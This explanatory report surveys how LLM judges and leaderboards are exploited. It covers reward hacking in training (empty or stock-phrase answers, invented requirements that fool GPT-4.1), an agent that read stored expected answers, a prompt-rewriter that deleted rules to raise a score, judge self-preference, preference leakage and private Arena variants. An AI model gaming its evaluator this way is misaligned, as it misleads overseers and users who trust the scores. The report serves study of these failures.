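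Blocking one weakness did not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the type of answer that had become common the first time. Exploitation then started with a different type of answer, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### A weak model against stronger judges

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was far less capable than its judge, gpt-oss-120b, but it didn't need to be more capable to fool it. It made more than a million attempts and received a score for each, while the judge assessed every answer without learning from earlier ones. A common argument for LLM judges doesn't account for this difference. It holds that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a strong judge should be able to see through a weak model.

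The Llama model had also trained against a small judge that imitated gpt-oss-120b, rather than against gpt-oss-120b itself. The weakness this training exposed was also present in the original.

The weakness also carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, where Liu and colleagues entered their Llama model. This benchmark uses different requests and has GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers. In creative writing, the model beat the reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2. On the benchmark's hard prompts, where the reference model is o3-mini, the Llama model scored only 39.1 percent.

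A second Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style, which removed part of the model's advantage. Without it, the model scored 99.2 and 97.2 percent. One of the model's tricks was to invent extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark the other answer down for missing them.

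So a developer may not need access to a shared judge to exploit it. Training against a small imitation of another strong model can be enough. A developer could also exploit the judge by accident, by training against a cheap judge in good faith and ending up with a model that ranks high on a public benchmark for the wrong reasons. In this case anyone who read a few answers would have noticed the problem, but an automated leaderboard can publish a score without anyone reading the answers.

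It is less clear how far the result generalizes. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. The two Qwen models given the same training did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard-V2, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the starting model.

Other studies find that attacks on one judge also work on others, but unevenly. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched six general-purpose models for short, ordinary-looking texts that made them accept a wrong answer to a problem, then tried the texts on judges not used in the search. On three of four sets of problems, at least one text fooled Omni-Judge, a specialized judge, on more than 96 percent of the problems. The texts fooled General-Verifier, another specialized judge, on less than 4 percent of the problems in every set. Texts found with a 3-billion-parameter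 Llama model also raised the share of bad answers that a 70-billion-parameter model rated 4 or higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 38 to 81 percent.

Those figures come mostly from tests in which the text replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues added the texts to a genuine but wrong solution, the average success rate was 58 percent on Omni-Judge and at most 23 percent on the Qwen and Gemma judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that during training on arithmetic word problems, models passed their judge's check more and more often without becoming more accurate, and that the errors they exploited also fooled judges from other model families.

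Before any of these experiments, researchers had deliberately cheated on automated benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues achieved an 86.5 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, by answering every request with the same irrelevant text.

### Whether exploitation arises unprompted

Zheng and colleagues set out to cheat, and Lyu and colleagues planted the worthless answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models learned to deceive a judge through training, without being shown how.

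*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a similar accident. The researchers were training a model on problems with known answers, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and became stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking these answers correct, even though it had the right answer for comparison.

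Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a half-billion-parameter model with Qwen3-30B as the judge, ten times on each of two sets of math problems, without giving the model any of the texts from their search. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs on the harder set collapsed, as did three of the ten on the easier set. Of these wrongly accepted answers, 88 percent were empty.

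A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the same judge less. In three runs on the harder set, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 of its wrong answers, all below the threshold for collapse. The larger model could solve more of the problems, so it had more chances to earn a reward with correct answers.

All five runs with General-Verifier as the judge collapsed, even though it had resisted almost all the transferred texts. In training, when a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier tended to make up the missing answer and then approve it. A developer who had tested it only against known tricks would have concluded that it was safe.

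Training against a judge does not always lead to exploitation, at least in short runs. Lyu and colleagues also did three training runs without planted answers, against the most vulnerable of their main judges, and saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model for 500 steps at a much higher learning rate, so their collapse rates may not apply elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' models took 700 steps or more to learn their most effective trick, so a developer who tested a judge with a shorter run would have missed it.

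Even with a rubric, a judge can give high scores to answers that simply claim to be correct, according to *OPD Before RL* (2026). After 600 training steps, one model received full marks for every answer in 41 percent of its groups of eight, so the rubric no longer separated better answers from worse ones in those groups.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Developers can optimize against a judge without changing a model's weights. Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions, a judge scored the agent's work, and the system kept the changes that raised the score. The agents reviewed contracts, legal compliance and code for commercial use.

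In one case, the judge checked whether the agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The rewriting model identified which terms the judge favored and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent got no better at finding problems.

Some of the false gains came from the system around the judge. In early tests, agents with access to files found stored results containing the expected answers, and they passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts. Without that access, they passed 68.1 percent. The cheating came to light because one case was faulty and no honest agent could have passed it. In another test, a data error had marked contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the faulty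 labels and counted this as a mistake. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

The judge itself made no error in these last two cases, but the effect on the score was the same, so no one could have told the difference from the scores alone. Wahi's account is a field report by a single author, and the test sets held between 9 and 100 cases, so the percentages are rough. The mechanisms are easier to trust than the percentages because Wahi traced each one to a specific change.

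### Judges at the 2026 frontier

One objection is that most of this evidence comes from small models and from judges that are now old or were never strong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Li and colleagues' judge had only 30 billion parameters. If newer judges lack these weaknesses, the problem may be disappearing.

Newer judges resist the known tricks better. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tried ten meaningless answers on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66 percent of the time on average and GPT-4o 10 percent, but OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1 percent of the time. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One rejected almost everything on their list except one type of answer, which it accepted 85 percent of the time. The other accepted no type more than 1.5 percent of the time. Lyu and colleagues did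 not train a model against this second judge because they expected the known tricks to earn too little reward for the model to learn them. It is therefore still unknown whether training would have uncovered a new trick.

The best evidence on frontier judges comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, or gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

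When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose sharply while the panel's soon leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items the model had gained credit for since the previous check. Early in training, all three panel judges rejected 39 percent of these items in medicine and 63 percent in science. By the end, they rejected 65 percent in medicine and 75 percent in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel rejected between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

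In this study, a fixed test did give useful warning. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical rubric items and 76 percent of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent in both fields. Agreement seems informative when judges are this far apart, but much less so when they are within a few points of each other, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses mostly did not transfer to the frontier panel, whereas the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment did fool GPT-4.1. The type of error may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mainly careless. It gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, left the required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic. A more careful judge makes fewer of these mistakes. gpt-oss-120b made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions,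 but only about a seventh as many.

gpt-oss-120b held up here, even though Liu and colleagues' models deceived it thoroughly. The rubric may explain the difference, because a refusal is unlikely to satisfy a rubric that requires specific medical facts. But Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a Qwen model rather than a Llama model, and their medical results run only to about step 450, well before Liu and colleagues' models learned to deceive the judge. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

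The panel only checked answers that had been optimized against some other judge, which is an easier test than being the target. Wahi's report gives limited evidence on the harder test. All its judges came from a family of frontier models released in 2026, and rewriting an agent's instructions was enough to exploit one judge's preference for certain words.

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward a worse model. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the original Qwen model with the version trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

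The likely cause is that the rubrics gave about 90 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. A model can therefore raise its score by saying more, and some of what it adds will be wrong. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76 percent of their weight on things to include.

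## How judges favor their own outputs and those of related models

In the experiments above, someone had to find the judge's errors through training or by rewriting prompts. Some developers may benefit from a judge's errors without looking for them, because their models already write the way the judge does. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward models from the judge's developer or lineage. Both are systematic errors that can change a ranking because they help some entrants and not others.

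### Telling self-preference from quality

The simplest measure is the raw score gap:

raw gap = judge's average score for its own answers − its average score for other models' answers.

A strong model will usually show a positive gap because its answers really are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compare the judge with a gold judgment from other evaluators. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

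DBG score = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judgment gives it.

The gold judgment combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the larger model had a win rate of 66 percent according to the gold judgment and 63 percent according to human annotators.

The raw gap and the DBG score can have opposite signs. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0 percent of the time. That raw gap of 2.3 points suggests mild self-preference by Qwen. However, the gold judgment favored Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points, meaning it slightly underrated itself.

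A high DBG score can still come from poor judgment rather than favoritism. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10 percent of comparisons, its DBG score is 40 points, even though it doesn't favor itself. Random guessing may explain much of the 41.7 points that Qwen2.5-0.5B scored when paired with Llama-3.1-70B. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.1.

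Judges that give scores instead of picking winners raise another problem, since some are more lenient than others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this through regression. For a single judge, and leaving out a term for the quality being scored, their formula is

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + random error.

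Here *a* is the judge's leniency, and *b* is how closely its scores follow human ones. γ is self-preference, the extra credit the judge gives its own answer over an equally good one from an unrelated model, and λ is family preference.

Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same answers out of 10.

| | Judge's own answers | Unrelated models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 8.0 | 7.0 |
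| Average score from the judge | 8.8 | 7.5 |

The judge scored its own answers 8.8 and the other models' answers 7.5, a raw gap of 1.3 points. Human raters also preferred the judge's answers, scoring them 8.0 against 7.0 for the others. The judge's scores were therefore 0.8 points above the human ratings for its own answers, but they were also 0.5 points above for the other models' answers. Suppose that, among the other models' answers, the judge's score rises by 0.8 for each extra point from the human raters. Then *a* is 7.5 − 0.8 × 7.0 = 1.9, and the predicted score for the judge's own answers is 1.9 + 0.8 × 8.0 = 8.3. The actual score was 8.8, so γ is 0.5, less than half the raw gap.

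The regression relies on the human scores, so γ can come out too high if they miss real differences in quality. The estimate can also include the effects of other biases. For example, a judge that likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, will appear to favor its own outputs. The distinction hardly matters to rival developers, since the judge's own model benefits either way.

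### What the measurements show

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models then scored all the answers. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was significantly harsher on its own answers, mainly because it marked them down for faithfulness to the prompt. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

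These effects were often small, but so were the gaps between the models' scores. A shift of 0.02, about the size of the measured self-preference, equaled the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The main results held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from LLM judges from another family.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider spread on Arena-Hard, from −38 percent for GPT-4o to +90 percent for glm-4-flash. These figures compare each judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them, not with the answers' true quality. If the other judges all overrated GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o would appear to underrate itself even if its own ratings were accurate. This could be one reason why GPT-4o underrates itself here but overrates itself in *Play Favorites*, where people supplied the reference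 scores. The tasks also differed, and on Zhang and colleagues' own set of prompts the range was narrower, from −21 to +56 percent.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measures family preference without a gold judgment. It used judges from four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, only those of other models in its family and of models in the other families. The table gives the average support each family received, where 1 means winning every comparison and 0.5 means winning half.

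| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 0.076 more support than other judges gave it. Comparing different judges on the same family removes the effect of answer quality. Comparing one judge's support across families does not remove it, and all the judges tended to prefer Qwen's answers and mark down Yi's. By that second measure, the Qwen judge seems heavily biased and the Yi judge not at all. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160, while the Yi judge's gap was −0.004.

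Across the four families, models gained an average of 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from their own family. The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts, which they had for 248 of the comparisons.

Their method assumes that all the judges are equally sensitive to quality. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad gives every family about 0.5, which would help a weak family like Yi even without favoritism. That can't explain Gemma's result, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma more than half the support while the other judges gave it less. But the Gemma judge reversed its verdict on 78.8 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The researchers scored these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

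Rubrics might seem to leave less room for favoritism, since the judge only decides whether an answer meets each requirement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked at items that an answer had failed and calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes.

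A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were within the margin of error. On LiveCodeBench, where each rubric item asks whether code passes a particular test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be large even when both error rates are low. A judge that passes 1 percent of other models' incorrect solutions and 20 percent of its own has a ratio of 20, but it still catches most of its own mistakes. Some of the gap may also come from repeated mistakes rather than favoritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code could misunderstand it again when judging.

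Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, using a majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference because no program can check medical advice. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and rated itself about 4 points higher than the five judges did. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it was harder on itself. Across all judges, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and stronger on items that deduct points. HealthBench's usual judge, GPT-4.1, was not among the 12 judges tested, so the study did not measure its self-preference.

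The choice of format matters too. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise judging than with rubrics or numerical scores.

Similar patterns appear with images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 photographs and then score the captions. After the scores were adjusted for each judge's leniency and each writer's average quality, all 12 judges favored their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper and beehives, although the photograph showed a pile of wood and no beekeeper. The adjusted scores show how much a judge differs from the others, but not how many points its preference adds, so a small, consistent bias can look large.

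Many of the judges in these studies are now old. The models in *Play Favorites* and *Beyond the Surface* date from 2023 to early 2025, and Awuni and colleagues' 2026 paper tests families released in 2024. The newest judges are GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, from 2025. The studies agree that self-preference and family preference are common, but their estimates of how strong these preferences are may not hold for newer judges.

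### How much self-preference is deserved

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the paper then examined the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

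Much of the self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the strongest Llama model. On the other two kinds of task, the figures for both models were between 81 and 89 percent. Models that solved more problems were also better judges.

However, those percentages cannot rule out bias, because a judge that always chose its own answer would also get a high figure if its answers were usually correct. Bias is easier to see when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on factual questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but, when they were wrong, tended to choose their own answer more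 often.

This seems to contradict *Beyond the Surface*, where larger models showed less self-preference. The two studies measure different things. Let *w* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *h* how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and *l* how often it picks its own when it is better. The judge's overall excess of votes for itself is

(1 − w)h − w(1 − l).

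Suppose a strong judge deserves to win 90 percent of comparisons, and it picks its own answer in 97 percent of the comparisons it should win and 86 percent of those it should lose. It then gives itself 0.1 × 0.86 − 0.9 × 0.03, or about 6 percentage points, more wins than it deserves. A weak judge that deserves to win 30 percent and guesses at random gives itself 20 points more than it deserves. The strong judge is much more likely to pick its own answer when that answer is worse (86 percent versus 50 percent), but its answers are worse so rarely that its overall score looks better.

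Even a vote for one's own wrong answer may not be favoritism. A model that failed a question often can't tell which answer is right, and it might have been fooled by anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured

self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer,

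with the same rival answer on the other side both times. For tasks without a known solution, they used answers that other evaluators had rated inferior.

They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, and on average 89.6 percent of the self-preference disappeared. On factual questions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 percent chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers nearly the same chance.

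This is the right comparison for a shared leaderboard, because a judge that is equally easy for everyone to fool gives no developer an advantage. It also shows that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. But some judges were far above the average. On the same factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0 percent chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B the difference was 23.3 points. About a third of the original effect remained for these two large judges, and evaluators are more likely to choose a judge of that size than an 8-billion-parameter one.

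The two studies also differ on whether judges should reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, and long reasoning reduced it most. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results with their stricter comparison, and reasoning made self-preference worse in some Qwen models.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that models recognize their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that judges that were better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both judges chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This is evidence against recognition as the cause, at least for these two judges. Recognition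 also can't explain Awuni and colleagues' results, because the judges in that study never saw their own answers.

A broader explanation is that judges may give higher scores to familiar text, whether or not they wrote it. Familiar text has low perplexity, meaning that the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens (words or parts of words). Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge predicted the opening of every answer. The typical probability per token was about 50 percent for answers from the judge's own family and 25 percent for the rest. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61 percent.

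This makes familiarity a strong candidate for the cause of the preference, but it doesn't prove it. Some other feature of the answers could make them both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, with little change to the content. The DBG score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which has not been further trained as an assistant, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so style seems to account for part of the preference. However, rewriting removes both the cues a judge would need to recognize its own text and those that make the text familiar, so the test cannot separate recognition from familiarity.

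Judges may also favor models that work like them, for instance by making the same mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported such a link in 2025. A judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark that model's wrong answer correct. Roytburg and colleagues tested a version of this idea by using only substitute answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own. Their results changed little, which suggests that shared mistakes explain little of the self-preference that remained in their study. Shared mistakes could still matter for family preference, which the study did not measure.

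Shared training data could make a model's style familiar to the judge and lead both to make the same mistakes. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an image model from 2023, favored two of its successors. The first had reused LLaVA-1.5's training data and one of its components, and the second had learned partly from captions written by a related model. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both.

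### Preference leakage

In one common form of distillation, developers train a student model on answers written by a stronger teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge overrates students that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. They named this effect preference leakage.

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers to produce the student models. The teachers then served as judges and compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The students being compared started from the same base model and saw the same prompts, so they differed only in which teacher's answers they were trained on.

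For teachers *i* and *j*, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to student *i*, and let A(i) be the average of the win rates that the two judges give student *i*. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)].

If each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins, each student gets 60 percent from one judge and 40 percent from the other. The average is 50 percent, and the score is 10/50, or 20 percent. The table shows results averaged over the two benchmarks.

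| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In a symmetric case, a score of 23.6 percent means that a student wins about 62 percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38 percent when the other student's teacher is. The near-zero scores in the last row show that leakage doesn't always occur. GPT-4o and Llama may write too similarly for either judge to favor its own student much, but the experiment didn't test this. The score also can't show which judge was right, because it doesn't use gold judgments.

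The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students taught by GPT-4o or Gemini, the average leakage score was 23.6 percent when the teacher was also the judge, 8.9 percent when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, and 2.8 percent when it came from a different series in the same family. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the related teacher, and it was strongest in the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features, such as format, that recur throughout the teacher's answers.

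Small judges that learn from a stronger model's evaluations can also come to favor that model's answers, as Liu, Li and colleagues describe in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge from one company can therefore be biased toward another company's models.

### Which developers gain from a judge's family

If a shared judge comes from one model family, that family's developer is the most obvious beneficiary. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a judge from the same family as a candidate raised that candidate's win rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Between two equally good models, this would move the win rate from 50 to 56.7 percent, which is equivalent to about 47 Elo points. The typical gap between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was about 1.1 points of win rate when the researchers checked in May 2026. The two measures are not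 the same, but a bias this large could reorder a close field. In the study, replacing a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates changed 18.5 percent of outcomes.

Developers who build on the family's open models probably gain too. Koyama and colleagues studied four image models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, including some from other organizations. In nine of the 12 pairings where one of these models judged another, the judge favored the other model. This evidence is suggestive, but it is limited to image captions and a single group of four models.

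Developers who cannot build on the judge's family directly can gain the same kind of advantage through distillation. Suppose a developer can choose between two equally good teachers, one of which is also the judge on an important leaderboard. In a symmetric case like the one above, choosing the judge as teacher would raise the student's win rate against a rival taught by the other model from 50 percent to about 62 percent, without making the student any better for its users.

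None of these experiments observed developers choosing a teacher, so we can only infer that developers would benefit from choosing one related to the judge. The students in the main experiment each learned from one teacher, whereas a commercial developer usually mixes data from several sources, which weakens the effect. The advantage also depends on the judge, so a developer that cares about several leaderboards has less reason to optimize for any one judge. A student of GPT-4o would score higher when GPT-4o is the judge but might score lower when a Gemini model is, and the experiments do not show whether it would gain anything on Arena, where people vote.

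The advantage of training on the judge's outputs would shrink as more developers did it. Developers who trained on other data would rank lower because their models wrote differently, even if users liked the answers just as much. This could push developers to make their models more alike.

A developer can also gain this way without meaning to. Li, Sun and colleagues point out that researchers often use the most capable model available, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to judge the results.

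The developer of an old judge may not be the one that benefits most from its bias. GPT-4.1 still scores models on several benchmarks, but OpenAI's current models belong to later series, and leakage between different series was weak in Li, Sun and colleagues' experiment. A small developer's model that was trained heavily on GPT-4.1's answers might now be closer to the judge in style than OpenAI's latest model is. No one has measured this, and outsiders would find it hard to, because most developers do not disclose what they trained on. The same problem limits the regression in *Play Favorites*, which can correct for family preference only if the evaluator knows which models are related to the judge.

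## Submitting many variants and reporting the best

A developer can also climb a ranking by entering the same model more than once. Suppose two developers have equally good models and the scores contain some random error. With one entry each, both have a 50 percent chance of first place. If one of them enters two identical copies, there are three equally good entries, each as likely as the others to come first, so that developer's chance rises to 67 percent. With three copies it is 75 percent. In general, *k* copies beat a single rival with probability

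k / (k + 1).

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers *n* equally good developers, one of which enters *k* copies of its model while the others enter one model each. That developer takes first place with probability *k* / (*k* + *n* − 1), so in a field of ten developers, one that enters nine copies takes first place half the time.

Submitting several copies of a model can place it above a better one. Suppose a model is 10 Elo points worse than its only rival, and each entry's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single entry scores higher than the rival 24 percent of the time. With five copies, at least one does so 55 percent of the time.

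The copies may all appear on the public leaderboard, or the developer may test them privately and publish only the best.

### Meta's 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated private testing on Arena, which ranks models by human votes. They combined records of about 2 million battles (paired comparisons that visitors vote on) and audited 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's published data leaves out private models, so they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified each anonymous model's developer by asking the model who had made it and looking for consistent answers. Models can get this wrong, so the counts are estimates.

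They attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, Meta's total was 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta was preparing Llama 4 during these months, so its lead may not be typical.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's open model to voters less often than proprietary ones.

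Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That score placed second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The version Meta released for download was a different one. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

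Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

A fall of 30 places is too large to blame on luck in the voting. Meta had tuned one model to please voters and released another. Private testing may have helped Meta choose which variant to show, but we can't tell from the public evidence how much it added.

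### How much private testing raises a score

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that draws many variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and keeps the highest scorer. The paper's results are inconsistent: one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena objected in a public reply that these figures depended on the researchers' arbitrary choice of the spread of scores. Arena's own simulation used identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

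A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck. Against evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes leave a random error of about 6 Elo points in a model's score. The highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 times that, about 14 points. With 1,000 votes per model, the highest would average about 25 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanies Arena's reply, adds that this advantage fades after release because the site keeps collecting new votes.

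Even 11 points can matter in a close field. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026, the top model beat the 20th only 58 percent of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place, so an extra 11 points would move a model up nearly four places.

Real variants also differ in their true Arena scores, and more voting doesn't erase those differences. If the true scores of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 25 points, the best is about 47 points above the average variant. The disagreement is mainly over this part of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7* calls it legitimate, because helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best model elsewhere. Users benefit if the winning variant reasons better, but they may not if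 it won by writing longer answers with more emoticons, and new votes from the same voters will not reveal the problem.

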